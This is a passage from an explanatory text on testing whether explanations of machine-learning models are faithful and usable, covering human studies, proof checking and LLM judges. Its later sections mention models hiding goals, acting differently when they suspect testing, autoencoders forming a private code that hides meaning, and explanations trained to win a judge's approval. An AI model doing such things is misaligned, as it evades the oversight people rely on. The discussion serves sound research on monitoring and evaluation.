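| People predict from explanations of controlled correctness | How faithful the explanation is | Readers can use this kind of explanation |
| Researchers compare a heatmap with a planted cue | What the model relies on | The explanation is faithful for this model |
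| People predict a real model | Only the model's outputs | Explanation and reader work together on these cases |
| Investigators search for a planted behaviour | The behaviour | Investigators and tools work together on this model |

An experiment that tests an explanation and its reader together can give different results for different readers. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behaviour, then had other AI models read the explanations and predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak readers and misled strong ones. Fidelity doesn't depend on the reader, so neither result could measure it.

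An experimenter could reduce the problem by testing the readers first. Participants would get a true explanation of a model with a planted cause, and a false one that sounded just as good. Those who predicted the model's behavior well only with the true explanation could go on to an explanation of unknown fidelity. If they then predicted poorly, the explanation would be the most likely cause. Fewer than half of Baer and colleagues' participants scored 80% or more with perfectly correct heatmaps, so many people might not pass the first stage. The second stage would also have to resemble the first, and a natural cause may be harder to explain than a planted one.

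Someone who can edit the model's input could also skip the readers, raise the refused applicant's income and run the bank's program again. Karvonen and colleagues concede that, in their own test too, anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its effect. They think such tests are still useful for deciding how far to trust a tool on questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. For the bank's program, people are needed to test whether an applicant can use the true explanation, which is a separate question from fidelity.

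## What people can follow when models are large or complex

An applicant can use the true explanation of the bank's refusal partly because the bank's program is tiny. It computes 3P + L − 0.2I, which takes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, and then compares the result with 2. Most models that need explaining are far bigger, and beyond some size people can no longer check even a true explanation.

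### Where the limit lies

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, set a strict standard for understanding a model, called simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The same standard applies to explanations, because readers who cannot hold the steps in mind and work through them in reasonable time cannot check the explanation and have to take it on trust.

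People will disagree about how long is reasonable to spend working through a model, but Lipton expected their answers to differ by only a few orders of magnitude because human capacity is so limited. One reader might give up after ten steps and another after ten thousand. Nobody will work through a billion steps, which would take about 32 years nonstop at one step per second.

No type of model is always simple enough for people to follow. A weighted sum with thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also distinguished the size of a model from the work needed to produce one output. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each decision follows a single path, so a reader could check one decision even if they couldn't follow the whole tree.

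Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had people run models by hand. They analysed answers from 930 participants, who each worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a very small neural network. Worksheets led them through the arithmetic for the last two. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could still see the earlier calculations on the screen but had no space to redo them.

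| Model | Ran the model correctly | Right about the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the first two columns. People did somewhat better than that when running the neural network, but their answers about the changed input were statistically indistinguishable from guesses. Many carried out every step correctly without learning how the model behaves, so following the steps is easier than keeping them in mind.

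Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer needs for each task. A path through five levels of one tree took 17 operations, and a path through ten levels took 32. People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, and some spent more than half an hour on a single one. The researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. Only neural networks required that many, though, so the difficulty could come from the type of model instead of the number of operations.

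### What slows readers down

Two explanations of the same length can take very different amounts of effort to follow. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which features of an explanation demand the most effort from readers. They wrote sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Under one rule, the system recommends dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if the alien is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's situation would affect it.

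The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts and how often the same condition came up. A new concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules, sometimes under a name of its own. The table gives the estimated effect on the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
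| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each recommendation | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of repeating conditions could be due to chance. Designers of rule-based explanations had worked hard to avoid such repetition, but Lage and colleagues suggest they should worry more about length and new concepts.

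Naming a concept made people slower, although a name shortens the rules that use it. Lage and colleagues think the separate definition may have made the explanation harder to scan, since readers had to find two lines instead of one. Participants saw each concept only briefly, so a name might help after more practice.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but that doesn't mean people can follow rules of any complexity. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants probably took longer on harder rules instead of making more errors. The researchers expect that a deadline would lead to more errors. They also kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others failed the practice questions, so ordinary readers would presumably do worse.

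Ratings matched difficulty fairly well in this experiment. People rated an explanation as harder to use when it had more lines or more new concepts, and both features also tended to slow them down. However, faster participants earned more per hour, so people may have disliked whatever lowered their hourly pay. Still, readers seem better able to judge how much effort an explanation takes than whether it is true.

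### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can follow a model notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two features or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models almost always predicted the same rounded price, so the groups differed mainly in what they saw of the model.

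People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few people would use it, so its prediction was far too high. The participants who could see that figure had the best chance of spotting the problem, yet they corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US average, had the same result.

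Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the gap between those who saw the weights and those who didn't almost disappeared. People could apparently use the information once they knew where to look.

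The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no true price to compare with the estimates. A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms gives some support, since people who saw the model's weights estimated its price less accurately. All the participants were lay people, and an estate agent might have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms without help. But a weighted sum of two features is about as simple as a model gets, and seeing the weights still didn't help these participants catch a large mistake.

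### Models too large to survey

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process essentially opaque to people if their nature prevents them from knowing all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Large neural networks fit this description because a person would need more than a lifetime to work through the steps behind one output. The opacity depends on the observer, however, since another computer may be able to follow the same steps easily.

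Some large models are still understandable. Adding up a million bank deposits takes a million steps, but it's easy to see what the calculation does. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each of its parts makes sense separately. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts some computationally complex models as decomposable because they keep the effect of each feature separate, so a reader can look at each effect as a curve.

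Reading a model part by part can also mislead people. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's characteristics. People at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, so vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who looked only at the weight for vaccination could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines, even though the weight is correct.

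A single unit in a neural network may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested whether units become easier to interpret as vision models grow. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine models, neither a larger network nor more training data made units easier to interpret, and none of the models did better than GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. The test covered only single units, so it could not show how units work together.

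In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the whole computations behind particular outputs of a language model. They used a simplified stand-in for the model, with parts that people can interpret. They got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts, and Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours per prompt, someone working 1,800 hours a year could study 600 prompts and explain about 150 of them satisfactorily. Better tools could reduce the hours, but people would still see only a sample of what such a model does.

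### Short or complete

An explanation of a large model therefore has to leave most of the model out. In the loan example, this does no harm, because "the postcode" is short and accounts for every decision. In other models, no single factor dominates. Suppose a bank's program checks for 200 warning signs, adds 0.02 to the score for each one it finds, and refuses anyone who scores above 2. An applicant with 150 signs scores 3 and is refused.

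The bank could name three of the signs, but that would leave out other causes that mattered. Removing those three would lower the score only to 2.94, and the applicant would still get no loan. They would have to remove 50 to reverse the decision. A list of all 150 signs would be accurate, but few applicants would check it or be able to use it.

The omissions would do less harm if readers knew what was missing. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do. They showed 200 people faithful explanations of simple models and asked them to judge some statements that followed from the explanation and others that went beyond it. For example, an explanation may give the smallest change to an application that would get it approved, but not how important the changed feature is in general.

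People found feature-importance scores and pictures of the model's decision boundary easiest to understand, but they also read too much into these most often. Diagrams or formulas of the whole model, and explanations showing the smallest input change that would alter the model's output, were harder to understand but misled fewer people. Participants who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation didn't contain the answer. An explanation can therefore be easy to understand, highly rated and entirely faithful, and still leave people with false beliefs about the model.

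Longer explanations don't reliably solve the problem. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and others in which people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of a recommender system. But in another study they cite, by Bussone and others, overly detailed explanations in medical software led people to trust the system more and rely on it too much. One possible reason is that detail reassures people even when they don't check it.

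### Using a simpler model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The model would then be its own explanation, so the explanation couldn't misrepresent how the model works.

Using a simpler model can reduce accuracy only slightly. In the apartment experiments, the two-feature model was almost as accurate as the one with eight. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, said it used logistic regression partly because people can interpret it. Rudin's reply is strong for a lender with a few dozen facts about each applicant.

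The case for simple models is weaker for tasks such as translating text or recognising faces, where nobody has a model that is both small enough to follow and good enough to use. People can also miss a simple model's mistakes, as the participants did when they overlooked the three bathrooms. A bank that adopts a simple model still has to find out whether its staff can oversee it, perhaps by planting a few strange applications and counting how many they catch.

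### Answering one question

Another reply is to keep the large model but explain only what someone has asked about. An applicant with 101 warning signs might ask why the bank rejected them but approved their sister, who has all but one of those signs. That one sign fully answers the question, even though the model checks for 200. Tim Miller found that people normally ask contrastive questions like this one, which make explanations shorter without making them false.

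The applicant can also check this answer without following the model's workings, if the bank lets them remove the sign and rerun the program. One run takes a fraction of a second, however many calculations it involves.

The applicant may wrongly conclude that this sign matters more than the others, when all 200 count equally and any one of the 101 would have made the difference. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations to fill the gaps. The bank could say that the sign decided the comparison with the sister and that removing any other sign would have had the same effect. This is still short, although the second part would be longer if the signs had unequal weights.

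Single answers also don't add up to an understanding of the model. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank ever discriminates would have to choose the right questions and might never think to ask about the sign that matters.

### Teaching new concepts

The bank with 200 signs could also say, "You have 150 warning signs, and our limit is 100." This explanation is short and complete because the number of signs is a concept that sums up everything the model uses, so the reader doesn't have to consider the signs one by one.

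Lage and colleagues explain this with George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that one item can contain a lot of information. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until a reader recognises the CIA, FBI and NSA, which someone who has never heard of the agencies can't do. A concept saves effort only after people have learned it, which may be why new concepts slowed people down so much in the experiment with the aliens.

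Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people strategic ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They kept the ideas that seemed new and that another program could learn. Four grandmasters solved chess positions based on these ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero would make, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

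The study had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice. They were also among the best-prepared students anywhere, and chess let them see whether a move worked. Someone learning a concept from a medical model would need years of training in medicine and might have no quick way to check their understanding. The researchers had also selected ideas that looked teachable, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn. But it suggests that teaching can extend what people are able to follow.

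A test of whether grandmasters understand AlphaZero would have to measure more than how well they play. They might learn to choose its moves without knowing why it chooses them, just as a reader can predict the bank's decisions from a false explanation.

### A proof that nobody has to follow

Mathematicians have found a way to rely on arguments too long for anyone to check by hand. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The written version has 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). Another version is in Lean, a computer language for proofs, and the Lean software checks that each step follows from the ones before.

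The software verified that the formal theorem follows from its definitions. It couldn't verify whether those definitions describe Yang–Mills theory, so a committee of five experts took on that question. In their 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

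On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues described the theorem that OpenAI had first offered as the test of its claim as "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it relies on, a problem that no proof checker tests for.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains why it can be hard for people to check that a formal statement means what it should. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this error quickly. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions,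 and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

A successful proof is some evidence that the statement is right, since a careless definition often makes a theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. This protects mathematicians from the mistake about Fermat, but they can still prove a true statement that is weaker than the one they wanted, like the first Yang–Mills theorem. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

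The same division of labour could work for some explanations of models. A computer can prove that the postcode decides every case in the original loan example, so the applicant only has to understand the claim. They should still watch for claims that are too weak. A computer could also prove that "the postcode affected your score", but that would also be true of a model in which the postcode never changed a decision.

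Explanations of large models are harder to check by computer. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are about 10³⁰ possible cases, too many to run one by one, so a computer would need a proof that covers them all. And an explanation such as "the model chose B because a professor preferred it" has no agreed formal meaning, so there is no definite statement to prove. A language model could check the explanation instead, but without the guarantee that Lean gives.

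A proof checker also doesn't satisfy people who want to understand a result. Physicists can now rely on the theorem without reading 1,147 pages, but they may still want to know why it is true. Douglas and colleagues plan to organise meetings to help people understand the results. Similarly, an auditor might accept a machine-checked guarantee that a lender ignores race, but an applicant who was refused a loan still needs a reason they can follow.

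## Whether language models can judge in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models in their place. An LLM judge can rate an explanation as a person would, or it can use the explanation to predict what the model being explained will do. Researchers can check a prediction against that model's actual output, but they can usually check a rating only against another judge's rating.

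### How closely the ratings match

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of people and language models in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*. They showed 38 people the measurements of irises that a small neural network had sorted into two species. Each flower came with a LIME attribution, an explanation based on similar flowers, or no explanation. Participants named the species and rated the explanation on five scales, such as how well they understood it and how much they trusted it. The researchers then gave the same tasks to two older language models, GPT-4o and Mistral-7.2B, running each model 38 times.

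The people and both models gave lower ratings when there was no explanation, but that was an easy test. People's ratings of the two real explanations didn't differ significantly on any scale, while GPT-4o's differed on all five and Mistral's on four. One likely reason is that 38 answers from one model vary much less than the answers of 38 people, so even a slight preference looks statistically significant. Explanations helped people name the species, but GPT-4o was about equally accurate with or without them. Wang and colleagues concluded that language models weren't ready to replace human judges.

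In later studies, how well LLM judges agree with people depends heavily on what they have to rate. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 between people and LLM judges on the quality of descriptions of a network's parts. Kappa was only 0.48 on whether a plan for testing such a description was sound, but people also agreed less with each other about that. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), LLM judges assessed passages meant to justify predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, though these figures are very uncertain because they come from only 30 documents.

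A language model can also agree with people on average and still misjudge single cases. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate five other models' one-sentence interpretations of excerpts from interviews with teachers. Its scores broadly matched people's views of which models did better, but its faithfulness and correctness scores for individual excerpts often differed from people's, especially when a speaker's meaning wasn't literal. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to screen out weak models. That may be enough for a developer choosing between explanation methods, but not for a refused loan applicant, who needs to know whether one particular explanation is good.

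### Language models as participants

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, put 14 language models through adapted versions of five experiments that other researchers had run on people. They then compared the results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Task | Items compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Say how likely you are to see a recommended film | 6 explanations | 0.76 |
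| Learn a rule from explained examples | 3 explanations | 0.71 |
| Classify cases with an AI's advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Improve a model by changing its training data | 3 explanations | 0.57 |
| Rate plans for getting a refused loan | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The loan figure measures something slightly different, which is whether the models, like people, were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes.

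The overall average correlation was 0.65, but the three tasks with only three items are weak tests of any single model. Three items have six possible orders, half of which correlate positively with the human order, so a random ranking would seem to agree with people half the time. The positive correlations of nearly all 14 models on these tasks are stronger evidence, although models with similar training may tend to rank items in similar ways. Two versions of Claude tended to reverse the human order on the task of improving a model.

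Kenny and colleagues explain why a biased judge might still rank explanations correctly. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high will still show which of two rooms is warmer. In the same way, a judge is sure to preserve the human order of explanations A and B if

|error on A − error on B| < |people's average for A − people's average for B|

Suppose people rate explanation A 5.0 on average and explanation B 4.5. A language model that adds a full point to both will still rank A first, but one that adds 0.2 to A and 1.0 to B will rank B first, by 5.5 to 5.2. This could easily happen if B is longer or more fluent and the model's ratings depend more on those qualities than people's do. Kenny and colleagues therefore expect the most reliable rankings when the explanations are of clearly different types and people's results for them differ widely. Researchers comparing two similar methods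 can't count on either condition.

### Agreement with people is not fidelity

The models matched people best on the film task, which came from Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl's experiment. People in that experiment preferred the kind of explanation that Bilgic and Mooney later found misleading, so a model that reproduces their ranking also reproduces a preference for persuasive explanations. Better agreement wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that matched people perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. If people find "low income" a more convincing reason for the bank's refusal than "the postcode", the model would rate it higher too.

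*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. GPT-5.4 rated explanations from five methods on eight qualities, playing the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Its ratings correlated at 0.69 with those of 48 people, who had each rated six explanations of predictions about a phone company's customers.

One question asked how closely the explanation reflected the model's "real reasoning". For SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared GPT-5.4's answers with the results of a deletion test. The correlation was −0.13, so explanations that did better on the test got, if anything, slightly lower ratings for faithfulness. The ratings correlated much more strongly with stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly (0.75 on one measure). Stable explanations aren't necessarily faithful, since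 a method that gave the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable but provide no information about the model.

The deletion test is unreliable, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that GPT-5.4's ratings were wrong. But GPT-5.4 had little basis for getting them right. It saw the type of model, the explanation method, the prediction and some of the input, but it couldn't run the model. Differences between explanation methods accounted for about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness ratings, so it may have been rating the methods by reputation, with SHAP at the top. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human raters applies here too, because GPT-5.4 couldn't compare the explanations with the model's calculations.

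### Predicting a model from its own explanation

A judge's predictions can be marked right or wrong. Mayne and colleagues used such predictions to test the self-explanations of 18 language models, with 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, business and ethics.

In one dataset, a language model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same data who differs in no more than two features, perhaps age and blood pressure. Five other language models predict the first model's answer for the second patient, once with only the first patient's description and the model's answer, and once with the explanation as well. The first model then answers for the second patient, and the researchers count the correct predictions. Unlike a hint test, this test still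 works on models that ignore bad hints.

Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote them. These gains are small partly because the predictors were often right without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues also express the gain as a share of the largest gain possible, and on this scale the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The average was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diabetes.

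Explanations can help on average even if some of them mislead. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model they examined and about 7% for frontier models. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two people had different levels of education, but not when they differed in sex or race. The researchers take this as a sign that models have trouble describing complicated reasoning, not that they are hiding bias.

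A good explanation can still lead to a wrong prediction, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score only 78%. The model's explanations scored 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

The researchers also replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better for all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points on the normalised scale. For GPT-5 models, for example, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. An unrelated model with no access to the original model's workings could therefore supply roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

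The outsider's explanation may have been accurate, since two models that give the same answer may have reached it in similar ways. It may also have helped just by pointing out which features usually matter for heart disease. Only the remaining tenth is good evidence that a self-explanation contains something only the model could report. The rest still matters to anyone predicting the model, but it is weaker evidence of fidelity than the overall scores suggest.

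### When the text adds nothing

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result with a different kind of explanation. The researchers calculated SHAP scores for a program's forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the scores into short texts, using a procedure whose results had earned high marks for quality in earlier work. The researchers then tested whether the texts helped with several tasks. The same two models made all 2,730 judgments, and no people took part.

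| Task | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with the input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five other weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. With just 60 weeks of data, the experiment could have missed moderate improvements on the second and third tasks.

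For the last task, the researchers falsified the past consumption figures to show low consumption in cold weeks and high consumption in warm weeks. The texts described the program's calculations from these figures as if nothing were wrong. Without a text, the judges called 95% of normal forecasts and 70% of corrupted ones reliable. With a text, they called 98% and 85% reliable. The texts made the judges more likely to accept both kinds of forecast, especially the corrupted ones. A correct description of a calculation can therefore make it harder to notice that the calculation started from false data.

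Lukassen and colleagues also tried a placebo, a text about a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no text, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real text. They conclude that the presence of a text raises confidence regardless of its content. But the increases are tiny, and the one for the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance.

The researchers suspect that people would be misled even more, because fluent writing sways them more easily. On the first two tasks in the table, though, people might benefit from the text even though the judges didn't. The judges had the SHAP scores in both conditions, and the text mostly put those scores into words. These two language models gained little from the text because they could already read the scores, but it is meant for people who can't, and a homeowner might gain a lot from it.

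### Text that only a machine can use

With a natural language autoencoder, people play no part in judging explanations. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. The autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a few English phrases, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from those phrases alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original. Researchers at Anthropic built such systems for several Claude models, and the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

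Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. They imagine a text describing an activation that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and claiming that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may be able to reconstruct the activation from the mention of "sorry" alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false one in similar words, would hardly change the score. A text with a high score could therefore give a person the wrong answer about why the model acted.

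A true text may not explain anything. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may represent Texas internally before it answers "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps a reader see how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A score based on reconstruction would still rate the two phrases equally if they led to equally good reconstructions.

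In the extreme case, the two copies could develop a private code in which each nonsense word stood for some pattern of numbers. The reconstruction could then be perfect even though the text meant nothing to a person. Anthropic's researchers guarded against this by starting the training with summaries written by Claude and penalising the first copy for departing from that style. They also paraphrased the texts to look for a hidden code and found little evidence of one. These precautions keep the text readable but don't ensure that it is accurate.

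The evidence so far supports Šekrst and Geld's distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system by Chalnev whose texts could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations were better at categorising them. Anthropic's researchers found that removing a true claim about the input from their texts usually worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than removing an unrelated false one, which suggests that the score rewards closeness to the subject as well as accuracy. The share of invented details didn't fall during training.

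Anthropic's researchers don't treat reconstruction as proof, and they check important findings in other ways. In one case, the text indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", calculated how this altered the reconstruction, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld suggest using this method to test individual claims. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

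### What checks the judge

If researchers use a language model because they don't trust people's ratings, they need some reason to trust the model. A second model could check the first, but it would need checking too. Asking a model to explain its ratings only produces another explanation to evaluate.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare two summaries of a document, one by an older program and one by a language model. They hid the labels identifying each summary's source, showed them correctly, swapped them, or replaced them with meaningless badges. The judges' rankings and stated reasons shifted with the labels, although the summaries stayed the same. A reader who saw only the stated reasons might never suspect that a label had influenced them. Making a judge write down its evidence before scoring reduced the labels' effect considerably.

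Researchers can stop the regress by testing the judge on cases where they already know the answer. Suppose they have 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful explanations of models with a planted ground truth. The judge approves 90 of the faithful ones and 20 of the unfaithful ones. It then approves 62% of a new batch. If *f* is the share of the new batch that is faithful,

0.9*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*) = 0.62

so *f* is 0.6. The researchers can estimate how many explanations are faithful even though the judge makes mistakes, because they know how often it makes them. They can also work out that an approved explanation has an 87% chance of being faithful (0.54 ÷ 0.62). No further judge is needed, since the known answers come from how the researchers built the models and not from anyone's opinion of the explanations.

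The same approach works for autoencoders. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with English essays by writers who each have one of nine native languages. The researchers know each writer's native language, so they can check whether the text produced from a model's activations reveals it. A correct text shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model used it.

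Calibration works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on new cases. Suppose the new explanations are more persuasive, and the judge approves 50% of the unfaithful ones instead of 20%. The same 62% approval rate would then mean that only 30% of the batch is faithful. Such a rise in errors is likely when developers train a model to win the judge's approval, because training will favour explanations the judge wrongly approves. Developers would need to keep testing the judge on new explanations whose faithfulness is known, written in the same style as the ones it is judging.

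Šekrst and Geld point out that known answers are missing where people most want them. Nobody can look up whether a model in everyday use is secretly pursuing a goal or believes it is being tested. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in another model and test the judge on that, but planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arose naturally. A judge's record on planted cases is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it will judge models in everyday use.

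The known answers used to test a judge should also depend on what it is meant to measure. Researchers can use a planted cause to test whether a judge recognises faithful explanations, but not whether it can tell which explanations people will understand. To test that, they have to compare its verdicts with how well people do on a task, so they still need some experiments with people.
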